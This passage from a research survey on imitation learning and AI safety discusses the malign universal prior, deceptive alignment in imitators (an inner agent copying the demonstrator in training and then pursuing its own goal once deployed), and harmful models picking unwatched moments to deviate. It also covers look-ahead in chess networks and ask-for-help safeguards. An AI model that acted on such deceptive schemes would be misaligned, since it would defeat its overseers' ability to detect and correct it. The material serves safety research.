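4. The predictor gives their universe some credence, because it has explained the data correctly so far.
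5. At a moment that matters, the beings broadcast a "mistake" that serves their interests, and an imitator that relies on the prediction acts on it.

Xu's restatement, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, mainly argues that many of the programs in the Solomonoff prior contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will try to influence it and succeed.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the explanation does not need the beings. To choose what to broadcast, the beings must sample from some distribution over important worlds that somebody could exploit. A program that samples from the same distribution directly makes the same predictions without the beings, and so should be shorter. The beings also have to specify where in the target world the observations come from, which takes as many bits as it does for an ordinary hypothesis.

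Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, used to be sceptical of the argument but now takes it more seriously because of the bits needed to specify the sensor's location. The universal prior does not include the assumption that the predictor is running on a computer somewhere, so an ordinary hypothesis needs extra bits to pick out a sensor on an inhabited planet instead of the inside of a star. The beings would be interested only in worlds with decision makers, so their hypothesis includes much of that information with few extra bits. Wyeth is unsure whether this advantage outweighs the bits needed to describe the beings' own universe.

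Wyeth also lists what the scheme needs. The beings' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enough computing power to run huge numbers of simulations. The beings must care a great deal about other universes, and may have to coordinate with rivals who have had the same idea. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. Another objection, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the beings must understand the predictor well enough to control it while using much less computing power than it does. A reply given there is that algorithms of very different efficiency often solve the same problem.

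No trained network closely resembles this predictor. A network that has to choose an action in a fraction of a second can't simulate a universe until life evolves. The argument matters more for theorems about idealised imitators, which need some way to exclude harmful hypotheses, and theorists disagree about how many queries to the demonstrator that would take. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the advanced systems that people will actually build.

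### Deceptive alignment in an imitator

Of the ways an inner optimiser's own goal could produce imitation, the most worrying would be imitating in order to survive training. Hubinger and colleagues' examples of deceptive alignment involve learning from rewards, and they claim only that deceptive alignment might occur. Cohen and Hutter construct an equivalent example for imitation.

1. A network contains a part that predicts what the demonstrator would do.
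2. It also contains an agent with a goal of its own, which controls the network's output.
3. The agent has a correct model of its position: it runs on a machine on Earth, training will alter its parameters to make the demonstrator's actions more probable, and after training its outputs will affect the world.
4. During training it passes on the predicted human action, so that its parameters stay the same.
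5. In use it acts on its own goal.

The first objection is to the assumption about what the agent knows. During training, an imitator that learns from fixed recordings never observes its outputs affecting anything. An agent inside the imitator can treat the world as a source of inputs that lasts until the current computation ends. The agent would be no more accurate if it modelled itself as persisting from one update to the next, or even if it identified which part of the world it is.

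DAgger would give the agent more evidence about the effects of its actions, because those actions determine the situations in its next round of training. A large language model also trains on text about how engineers train language models. Cohen and Hutter would answer that knowing how models are trained is different from having a model of how one's own actions change the world. The objection is therefore strongest for plain behaviour cloning on data that contain nothing about how models are trained.

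Their other objection is that training updates should turn the agent into a constant that always approves, or put its parameters to other use. In training, the agent's only useful job is to approve the human prediction every time, and as they put it, "A rock could do that." The constant would be simpler, and the agent's parameters would reduce the loss more if they did something useful, such as recognising exceptions to the prediction. The agent can't prevent these updates through its choice of outputs, because it has only one acceptable output.

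It helps to look at what an update would do in a simple invented network. Let x be the agent's output, and let the network give the human prediction a weight of

g = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and the agent's own plan a weight of 1 − g. A small change in x changes g by g(1 − g) times as much. If x is 10, g is 0.99995 and the factor is about 0.000045, so hardly any of the training signal reaches the agent. The little that does reach it pushes x higher, towards more approval. It has the same effect whether the approval comes from a constant or from an agent that is biding its time.

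In this network, then, the error signal through the approval would not remove the agent, so other pressures would have to. One is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update unless the training data counteract this. Another is competition for parameters, which is weaker in a network with plenty to spare. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion remains plausible, but it depends on the training settings and the size of the network. They say this is not a "knockdown argument", and they put more trust in arguments that do not depend on architecture.

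If the agent and the prediction of the human use the same parameters, training can't simply delete the agent. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to name both the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording, and then trains only on pictures. It gets worse at naming artists as the shared parameters adapt to pictures. The comparison works less well for planning, because predicting a human planner requires planning. Training would preserve the ability to plan, and only the agent's separate goal would go unused.

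### When the imitation itself is the search

In most of the scenarios that Cohen and Hutter respond to, a component takes over the imitator for its own purposes. Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a mesa-optimiser this way. They use the term for a network that implements an optimisation process, not for an agent that has emerged inside the network.

A delivery robot that compares routes and picks the one ending nearest a red door is a mesa-optimiser of this simple kind. It uses its search on every training run, and the search picks a correct route each time, so there is no unused part for training to gradually remove.

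None of this contradicts Cohen and Hutter, whose conclusion is about extinction. But their paper gives much less support to the claim that imitators rarely pursue unintended goals, because a less harmful action is less clearly something no person would do. For example, a robot that takes parcels to the wrong door is still a tolerable imitation of a human courier, since human couriers also make that mistake.

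They also argue that regulators can treat imitation learners differently from agents that plan over the long term, and should not let burdensome rules for imitation learners delay restrictions on long-term planners. That advice is easiest to follow for a system whose behaviour comes from imitation alone. Developers who want a system to surpass its demonstrators often add training on rewards, and the argument from good imitation then no longer applies to the finished system.

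### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers can test whether a network trained to copy a planner learns to plan. The best-studied example is Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search visits promising moves more often, and the network's policy output learns to match each move's share of the visits, so the network imitates a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied a version trained by supervised learning on searches run by an earlier model.

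They removed the search and examined the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. The three key moves in each puzzle are the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. Leela keeps a separate internal representation for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for the third move in the representation of the square where the piece would land.

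- They overwrote the representation of a single square with one from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the third move's square lowered the score of the correct first move by an amount that would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Most other squares mattered far less.
- One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero had a large effect in more than 10% of the puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower.
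- A small classifier trained on the internal representations predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of classifier managed 15% on a network with random parameters.

Jenner and colleagues studied difficult positions and followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compared alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it does. When there were two good continuations and Cruz disrupted the squares of one, the network often switched to the other. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, although the effect was weak at that distance and varied greatly with the type of position.

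These results support the first step of Krueger's argument, that training on a planner's decisions can produce planning. However, Leela also learns to predict who will win the game, through a second output that shares most of the network with the policy. Some of the look-ahead may therefore have come from learning that prediction rather than from imitation.

### Finding the right move and playing another

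Krueger next argued that the learned process would not be exactly right. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found an example of this in the same network. They worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the final one.

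Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and found that look-ahead still worked, with future moves present in the network and influencing its output. But the solutions were mostly aggressive. In 87.3% of the puzzles the player had to give up material, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. The last layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

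To test whether this preference for safety caused the errors, they shifted the network's activations in a direction that reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on its moves. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made it solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved.

They also ran the original training search on each forgotten puzzle to check what the demonstrator would have done. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The network had therefore failed to copy its demonstrator in positions that had most likely never occurred in training. Its preference for safe moves, which is sensible in ordinary games, carried over to rare positions where the demonstrator would have attacked.

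A defender of imitation might be reassured that the learned planner erred towards caution, unlike the planner in Krueger's example, which had lost its limits. But this is one network playing one game, and caution in chess can lose. The case also shows that an imitator can contain a working copy of the demonstrator's reasoning and still act differently in unusual situations, which might worry the same defender.

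Evidence from other systems is less direct. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) could read plans square by square from the internal state of an agent that plays Sokoban, and some of those plans solved the whole level. That agent learned from rewards, so imitators are not the only systems that learn to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues cite work in which language models internally represented upcoming words in a poem or later steps in a block-stacking task. Predicting human text is a form of imitation, but representing later words or steps is weaker evidence of search than what Jenner and colleagues found.

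### What a search reveals about goals

An optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, must both search through options and select among them using an internal objective. The chess studies mainly identified the moves the network considers, and they show much less about the criterion it uses to choose between them. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

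Finding an objective inside a network would not be enough to predict its behaviour either. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it played. The network also contained a line of play that worked, so someone who had found only that line and the evaluation favouring it would have wrongly predicted that Leela would play the correct move.

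If researchers examined the delivery robot's internals and found that it compares routes, they would learn that it can probably find its way round a blocked corridor, but not whether its routes end at the addressee or at the red door. To find that out, they would have to test it with a parcel for the blue door, or find and change its internal representation of the destination.

Knowing that a network searches helps predict how much a wrong goal would matter. Hubinger and colleagues expect an inner optimiser under distribution shift to pursue its own objective more reliably than the training objective, because it computes its actions directly from its own objective. Its reliability depends on how well its search works after the shift. Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network failed on an enlarged level because its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers adjusted the network's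 weights to strengthen its planning, the plans reached further and it solved the level. The same repair in a robot that seeks red doors would let it find red doors further away.

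## Imitators that ask for help when unsure

A robot that has learned to seek red doors can still deliver its first blue-door parcel correctly if it stops at the junction to ask the courier the way. The difficulty is knowing when to ask. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) describe an imitator that asks when plausible explanations of the demonstrator's past behaviour imply different next actions. They prove limits on how often it asks and on how likely it is to do something the demonstrator would not have done.

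Most theory of imitation assumes that the environment resets between runs, so a robot that damages a lobby starts the next run with the lobby intact. In this setting, nothing resets and training never ends. The courier stays available, and when the robot asks for help, the courier chooses the next action and the robot carries it out. (In DAgger, the courier's answers serve only as training data.) The theorems compare the imitator with the demonstrator acting in the same environment, so δ_env drops out. If someone reorganises the office, the robot should ask for help more often rather than make more mistakes.

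### Acting only where plausible models agree

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model is a policy that can depend on the whole history so far. Each has a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the imitator does the following.

1. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probabilities the model gave to the actions the demonstrator actually chose, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These are the posterior weights. The imitator's own actions do not count, because they are no evidence about the demonstrator.
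2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the nth model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of the first n. The engineer sets α, a small number unrelated to the α of the maze experiments. At most 1/α models can pass.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these top models gives, and takes the action itself with that probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, called θ, it asks the demonstrator.

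In symbols:

P(imitator chooses action a itself) = lowest π(a | history) among the top models

θ = 1 − the sum of these lowest probabilities over all actions

Suppose two models remain when the robot reaches a junction. One gives left a probability of 0.9 and right 0.1, and the other gives left 0.8 and right 0.2. The robot turns left by itself with probability 0.8, turns right by itself with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.1. With exactly two models, the probability of asking, θ, is the total variation distance between their predictions.

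Suppose one model gives a 99% probability to going to the addressee's door, and the other gives a 99% probability to going to the red door. For a red-door parcel the models agree, so the robot never asks. For the first blue-door parcel, the lower of the two models' probabilities is 0.01 for each door, so the robot asks 98% of the time. The courier's answer then makes the red-door model 99 times less plausible relative to the other.

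The rule responds to disagreement between models, not to randomness in the demonstrator. If both models predict that the courier will pick each of two equally good corridors half the time, θ is zero and the robot also picks one at random.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator, and |A| the number of available actions. Theorem 1 limits the asking:

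expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ s, where s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite even over an endless run, the imitator must ask less and less often, though it may still ask infinitely many questions. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6 while the expected number of questions grew without limit. The theorem implies at most t^(2/3) × s^(1/3) questions on average over t steps.

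The cube appears because the imitator learns only when it asks. The proof bounds the squared disagreement on steps where the imitator sees the demonstrator choose. Those steps occur with probability θ, which is the third factor.

Theorem 2 concerns the true model:

P(the true model is among the top models at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w

This is because the reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight does not rise on average as answers come in. It starts at 1/w, so the probability that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w. If it never does, the true model's posterior weight stays at least α, and the model passes the test for the top set.

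While the true model is in the top set, the imitator cannot choose an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never chooses an action that the demonstrator would never take. The probability of any event that could not have happened under the demonstrator is therefore at most α/w.

For events that are unlikely but possible, the veto is weaker. Counting both its own choices and the demonstrator's answers, the imitator takes any action with at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's probability. These factors multiply over a run, and Theorem 1 limits θ only on average, so a rare event might coincide with a run in which the imitator asks unusually often. Theorem 5 allows for this. Let B be any event within the first t steps, and let b be its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout. Then

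P(B occurs and the true model is always in the top set) ≤ t²s / (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³, where x = t²s / (27b)

The bound approaches zero as b does, but slowly. When b is extremely small, squaring it divides the bound by about eight. Unlike the earlier limit on expected harm, δ × H, this theorem needs no maximum harm H, so it applies to disasters of any size. Theorem 5 also requires that the environment and the demonstrator respond only to the actions taken, not to who chose them.

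Cohen and colleagues also prove an upper bound on KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator) over the first t steps, which grows in proportion to t^(2/3). The average divergence per step therefore shrinks towards zero, but the total can still become large, so the theorem does not guarantee that δ_pol stays low over a long run.

### A travel agency with half a million models

The paper tests the imitator on an invented travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by marking four features as wanted or not, such as a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. For each client and feature, the employee marks "wanted" with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With 12 such probabilities, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models, one of which is true.

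A client leaves once the recommendations are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of four probabilities as under the right set. If a client always wants a Michelin star, a single recommendation of a restaurant without one is enough to make them leave.

With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per 32,768-step run over 20 runs, and no client left in any run. Clients make a request in three-eighths of the steps, about 12,300 times per run, so the imitator handled about 96% of requests alone.

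At step 1,000 of one run, for one client and one combination of features, the leading model gave a probability of 22.2%, and other top models gave between 11.1% and 44.4%. The imitator cautiously used the lowest figure, 11.1%, even though the model that gave it had a posterior weight of less than one in four million.

If all the models start with equal weight, w is 1/531,441, and by Theorem 2 the probability that the true model ever leaves the top set is at most 5.3 in a billion. The same bound applies to the probability of recommending an unstarred restaurant to the client who always wants a starred one.

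The other two theorems give no useful information about this run. There are 17 actions (16 combinations of features, plus doing nothing), so

s = 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵⁰

The sum of θ³ over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. Theorem 5 gives a limit below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), a number with about 27 quintillion zeros after the decimal point.

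Most of the gap between 10⁵⁰ and 487 comes from α⁻³, which contributes 42 of the 50 powers of ten. The theorem also has to hold for every possible collection of models, including ones in which each answer rules out only one model. The travel agency is a much easier case because one "not wanted" answer eliminates every model that gives that feature a probability of 1, which is a third of the original list, and each answer is informative about four features.

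Counting the questions better would not make Theorem 5 useful here. If the values of θ in a run add up to 487, the factors (1 + θ) multiply to at least 2⁴⁸⁷, or about 10¹⁴⁶. The argument would still give no useful bound for an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator.

### The true model and the choice of α

All the theorems assume realizability, meaning that the true demonstrator is on the list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in many settings, because a computational model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. They think it plausible that a close approximation would be enough if it also makes the bad events unlikely, but they leave the question open.

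The engineer also has to set α well below w without knowing w, and the paper offers no general method for estimating w. In Koen Holtman's example of an α that is too high, there are ten billion equally weighted models and α is 10⁻⁴. The top set then holds 10,000 models, and the true one is probably not among them. If those 10,000 all predict the same harmful action at the same moment, the imitator does not ask for help. With α below one in ten billion, the top set initially contains every model, so disagreement from the true one can make the imitator ask.

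However, a lower α raises the bound on how many questions the imitator asks. If an engineer always sets α to a thousandth of w, for a failure probability of 0.1%, this bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so halving w multiplies it by about 16. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether a better proof would remove it. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone for an initial period. Unless most models behave almost identically, this should rule out a large share of them and raise the true model's weight before the imitator starts.

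### How many questions would a harmful model cost?

michaelcohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presented the construction on the AI Alignment Forum as a way to bound what an inner optimiser could accomplish. (The name is Michael Cohen's username.) One of the models on the list could itself be an inner optimiser that predicts the demonstrator accurately for years and then proposes a harmful action. At that moment the true model gives the action a low probability, so the imitator asks, and the demonstrator's answer counts against the harmful model.

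In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano asked how many questions this would take and described a hard case. The imitator has N hypotheses about the demonstrator, one of them true, and faces N decisions. For most of the decisions, one false hypothesis makes a wrong prediction and all the others are right. For one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, only the true hypothesis is right and all the others predict the same catastrophic action. Because one hypothesis differs from the rest every time, the imitator cannot tell which kind of decision it faces and has to ask about all of them.

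The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. Christiano thought w was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would make the number of questions absurdly large. Cohen agreed that the number could not grow more slowly than 1/w in the worst case, and that the proven bound was worse.

But Cohen thought this case unrealistic for most of the learning. If the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half the models with a higher prior weight than the true one will have predicted something else. As long as each answer removes about half of them, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The remaining models are all capable, but some are honest and others would cause harm later. The number of further questions depends on the harmful models' prior weight relative to the true model's.

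Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm that makes this dependence explicit. It assumes two actions, hypotheses without randomness, and two known quantities: w, now a lower limit on the true hypothesis's prior weight, and h, an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all harmful hypotheses. The algorithm first discards every hypothesis with a weight below w. At each decision it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses behind each action, and then

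- takes an action if its total exceeds the other's by more than h, or if no surviving hypothesis supports the other action;
- otherwise asks the demonstrator.

A lead of more than h cannot come from harmful hypotheses alone, so the harmless ones would have chosen the same action without them. When the algorithm does ask, the two totals are close. While the surviving weight is much larger than h, each answer therefore removes about half of it. Once the surviving weight is down to about h, each answer still removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least w. The total is roughly

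log₂(1/h) + h/w questions

If h is 0.001 and w is one in a million, that is about 10 + 1,000, compared with up to a million in Christiano's case.

Christiano accepted this for deterministic demonstrators. He expected something like (h/w)² for random ones, where a harmful model could shift probabilities slightly instead of proposing an obviously different action. The disagreement was about the size of h/w, and Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A model might take a trillion bits to describe, and it would not be surprising if the honest version needed 100 bits more than an effective harmful one.

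Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter. A harmful model has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to deviate, so removing the second step should leave a simpler model. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and run it. A model of a human is probably compressible in this way. If the simplest model were honest, engineers could just use it and would not need to ask questions.

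They also disagreed about when harmful models would deviate. Cohen pointed out that one question can expose every harmful model that deviates at that moment. Many of them share the same best moments for causing harm, and no single model gains by choosing a worse moment just to use up the demonstrator's time. Christiano answered that if everyone knows a moment is closely watched, a competent model will choose another one. With a billion such models and a demonstrator who will answer only a billion questions, the damage should be at least as bad as that from the billionth-best opportunity.

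Kosoy first argued that a very high ratio would mean people were almost certainly living inside a simulation built by the harmful hypothesis, but withdrew this claim because of Christiano's argument about intelligent beings inside hypotheses. Kosoy then proposed a different prior that would remove the beings' advantage in locating the predictor. Christiano worried, however, that any remaining flaw in the prior could be exploited.

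No experiment has measured h/w, and it matters less for the delivery robot than for this debate. A red-door model shows its error at the first blue-door parcel, rather than behaving correctly until it can do the most harm. The answer to the robot's question then counts against every model that would have gone to the red door. The number of questions depends on how many different proxies remain plausible and how often one situation distinguishes several of them from the intended goal. The true model must still be among the candidates.

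### Stopping in an unfamiliar environment

Goel and colleagues use recordings made in advance instead of a demonstrator the learner can ask for help. The learner gets ordinary demonstrations from a training environment, but the recordings from the new environment show only the situations the demonstrator passed through, not the demonstrator's actions. For example, dashcam footage from another city shows where good drivers went but not how they moved the steering wheel.

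For demonstrators that do not act at random, their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows.

1. Find the policies that match every recorded action in the training environment, and choose one of them as the base policy.
2. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small set of the other matching policies as validators. The set should be one that usually disagrees with the base policy no later than any other matching policy would.
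3. Run the base policy until a validator disagrees, then stop or hand over to the demonstrator.

If realizability holds, the true demonstrator is one of the matching policies. The validators therefore usually stop the run before the base policy departs from what the demonstrator would do, even though nobody knows which matching policy is the demonstrator. The number of validators needed depends on the accepted error, not on the length of the run or the number of policies.

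Goel and colleagues prove that, with n recordings of each kind, the stopping rate in the training environment shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. So does the extra cost before stopping in the new environment, measured as a share of the maximum cost. The constants are large, so with a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, even ten million recordings of each kind only bring the guaranteed limit down to 4.6%.

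The algorithm may stop much more often in the new environment, where its stopping rate is at most the limit for the training environment plus the environment shift, δ_env. If δ_env is close to 100%, the robot may stay safe by handing over nearly every delivery.

When demonstrators act partly at random, policies can differ slightly at every step without clearly disagreeing. In that case, the algorithm adds up a measure of the difference between the policies' action probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a set limit.

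The experiments approximate this with neural networks trained on 30 demonstrations. When the policy stops, an expert that has also trained in the new environment takes over. The table shows how much of the performance gap between the base policy and the expert the handover closes, averaged over eight runs of 100 episodes.

| Task | Change in the new environment | Gap closed | Episodes stopped in the training environment |
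|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Selecting validators carefully made a clear difference only in Pendulum. When 5% of training episodes were allowed to stop, 0.2% of the gap remained with SeqRejectron and 27% with a random committee of the same size. In the other four tasks, a random committee did about as well as SeqRejectron, and so did a simple rule that stopped when enough of the trained policies disagreed.

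How the policies were trained mattered more. In BipedalWalker, near-copies of the base policy closed only 16% of the gap. The 51% in the table came from validators also trained to disagree with the base policy on recordings from the new environment. The measure of disagreement also mattered. In Space Invaders, comparing full action probabilities closed 68% of the gap when 5% of training episodes could stop, but comparing only each policy's most likely action closed 4%.

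The method helped less when the change did not lead to unfamiliar situations. It did not help the walker after a single shove at the start of an episode, because the later situations looked like those in training. With one version of the Space Invaders expert, handing over late was worse than not handing over. A courier who takes the controls when the robot is already on the stairs may have the same problem.

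These experiments measure performance and do not separate wrong goals from lost competence. A heavier pendulum or a weaker motor mainly tests competence.

### Asking a mentor in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent could benefit from asking for help. The agent had been trained with rewards and had learned to run to the right instead of to the coin. When it asked for help, a mentor agent that had been trained with the coin in random places supplied an action.

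The researchers first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure. They tried five measures of uncertainty, including the probability of its most likely action and the entropy of all its action probabilities. For each measure, they set thresholds from its values in ordinary training levels and tested the agent on 1,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent did better with each of the five measures than when it never asked, and the measures did not differ significantly from one another.

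But the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin in the middle of a level, where the two goals called for different actions. It asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had not ended. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because the mentor could then step in earlier.

Trinh and colleagues next trained an anomaly detector to recognise observations unlike those in training. It barely beat the uncertainty measures when applied to the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal representation, but only about as well as asking for help at random, and its requests had no apparent connection to the coin.

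To see how much better a method could do, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the test levels to choose between the agent's action and the mentor's. Both did far better than every other method. The controller given the image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, having learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. The researchers conclude that the agent's representation probably did not include the coin.

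An agent cannot be unsure about a feature it does not represent. The uncertainty measures also came from a single policy, so they could show how uncertain the policy was about its next move, but not whether a different goal would have required a different move. For example, an agent that has learned to go right would have little uncertainty about jumping over a coin, even if the intended goal was to collect it.

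### When every model has learned the same proxy

Engineers cannot compute posterior weights for every possible model of a courier, so a practical version of the conservative imitator would use a few separately trained neural networks. Suppose five networks have learned to go to the red door. When a blue-door parcel arrives, each gives the red door a probability between 0.98 and 0.99, so the robot goes there without asking at least 98% of the time. If a sixth network had learned to find the addressee and gave the red door only 0.01, the robot would ask for help about 98% of the time.

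Whether such a sixth network exists depends on training. If each network had an independent 1% chance of learning the intended goal, there would be a 95% chance that none of five networks would learn it, and it would take about 300 networks to have a 95% chance that at least one would. Networks trained in the same way on the same data are not independent, so even 300 might not be enough.

Vladimir Mikulik raised this objection to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Evan Hubinger added that there is strong evidence that models from the same training process behave alike, and that they may become more alike as networks grow.

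Goel and colleagues found an extreme case in an easier mode of Freeway, where the expert took the same action in every training situation and near-copies of the base policy never disagreed with it. Very consistent demonstrations are easy to copy closely, but they can also remove the disagreement that would prompt the agent to ask for help.

The variety among networks has to come from another source. Gerigk and colleagues found that policies built on different pretrained models relied on the same false cue to very different degrees, so mixing such models might produce useful disagreement. A more direct method, which worked in BipedalWalker, is to train networks to disagree on recordings from the new environment. But this requires recordings in which somebody has already delivered to the blue door, and the networks can also disagree about things that don't matter, which wastes the courier's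 time.

Agreement among the models can also hide the fact that the robot is missing information the courier uses. Suppose 30% of parcels are for the blue door, but the camera still cannot see the labels. To the robot, the courier seems to choose the blue door at random 30% of the time. After enough questions, all the plausible models agree on that figure and the robot stops asking. It then chooses the blue door at random 30% of the time and takes 42% of parcels to the wrong door.

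## Doing better than the demonstrator while staying close

An imitator that stops and asks for help may be safe in an unfamiliar corridor, but it is no better at the job than the courier. It can improve somewhat without leaving the demonstrations. If the courier's trips take between four and ten minutes, a robot that copies only the fastest ones will beat the courier's average. But suppose the best route takes two minutes and goes through a loading bay that the courier has never entered. A robot that took this route would leave the demonstrations because it had become good at its job, so policy-induced shift can come from ability as well as from error.

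### Copying a person or copying a learner

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) defends faithful imitation as the easiest route to an AI that shares a person's values. Any such AI needs a model of the person detailed enough to contain those values, and it must also act on them reliably. The second requirement is surprisingly hard to meet, but an imitator needs no separate mechanism for it because it acts by running the model. Wyeth compares the imitator to a brain scan running on a computer, which would normally care at least a little about its original, even if it ran much faster.

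The argument requires the copy to stay faithful in new situations and over long periods, but Wyeth suspects that imitation with massive neural networks is not safe by default. One reason is that predicting a person's words is harder than producing them, because the predictor has to estimate how likely each possible word was, while the person only has to choose one. A network that does this well may need abilities the person lacks, and might contain an inner optimiser smarter than the person.

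Wyeth accepts this, but notes that the gap disappears if the inputs fully determine the person's choices. Wyeth therefore proposes giving the imitator recordings of the person's brain activity, and using older recordings as training goes on so that it cannot read off a decision already made. The imitator should also be trained from scratch, so that it does not begin much smarter than the person. Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle is building a training environment in which the imitator never has to predict anything except the person.

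Wyeth also expects a "significant alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability in exchange for safety. Pure imitation would almost certainly gain less from extra computing power than the usual combination of a huge pretrained model and reward training. A faithful copy could still outdo the demonstrator by running faster and writing software tools it understands. To go much further, it would have to improve its own reasoning without changing its values, which remains a research problem.

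Byrnes (2026), in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, thinks the loss is much larger, because people keep learning and an imitator copies only a snapshot. Suppose a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is trained to imitate a program as it learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. The program improves by changing its weights, the adjustable numbers in its network. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes expects that over the next ten million moves it would not discover strategies the program hadn't found, because its temporary activity would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes in another network. An ideal learner that considered every possible program could find such strategies, since one of those programs is the game player with its learning rule, but a transformer can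 represent far fewer programs.

Imitating people raises the same difficulty. A model might be able to imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, without being able to imitate the learning that happens during that month. Byrnes allows that a model may be able to imitate a minute of learning.

Engineers could add a process that keeps changing the weights, but the system would then no longer be a pure imitator. In an exchange with Wyeth, Byrnes gave the example of a Pac-Man agent that learned from players who were kind to the ghosts. If the agent keeps training to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument no longer applies to such a system.

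One reply is that a language model can write down what it has worked out and read it back later. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment about a model whose training text contains no linear algebra. Byrnes predicts that even with textbooks on the subject and unlimited room for notes, the model could not extend the field, because it would have to make sense of the textbooks and its notes from scratch at every word. Other commenters attributed this limit to the transformer architecture rather than to imitation, and thought that a network with a large internal memory might learn how to learn. Byrnes does not settle how far leading language models, which also train on rewards, should count as imitators.

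Wyeth proposes training the system by imitation alone, but having it copy how the person learns. Training would select the learning algorithm that best matches the person from a broad family of them, and the system would then run it. Byrnes agrees that this could work in principle. Wyeth concedes that engineers would first need a very good continual-learning algorithm.

A chess example illustrates the disagreement between Wyeth and Byrnes. AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself, trains until its rating is 2,500, about grandmaster level. A second network learns from the record of that improvement and, with its weights frozen, tries to continue it to 3,500, far above any human. Both expect this to fail with current methods. Wyeth thinks a future imitator would succeed if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero does, but Byrnes finds that implausible.

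Even if Wyeth is right, copying a learner takes much more data than copying a skill. In the earlier elimination argument, 1,000 complete runs brought the limit on drift down to 1.8%. If a run is a month in which a courier gets to know a building, 1,000 runs add up to 83 years, and a courier can't repeat a run in a building they already know. Running the copy for a long time also causes distribution shift. Wyeth points out that no human has lived for 1,000 years, so it is unclear what a faithful copy would do after running for that long.

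### Reward training with a penalty for distance

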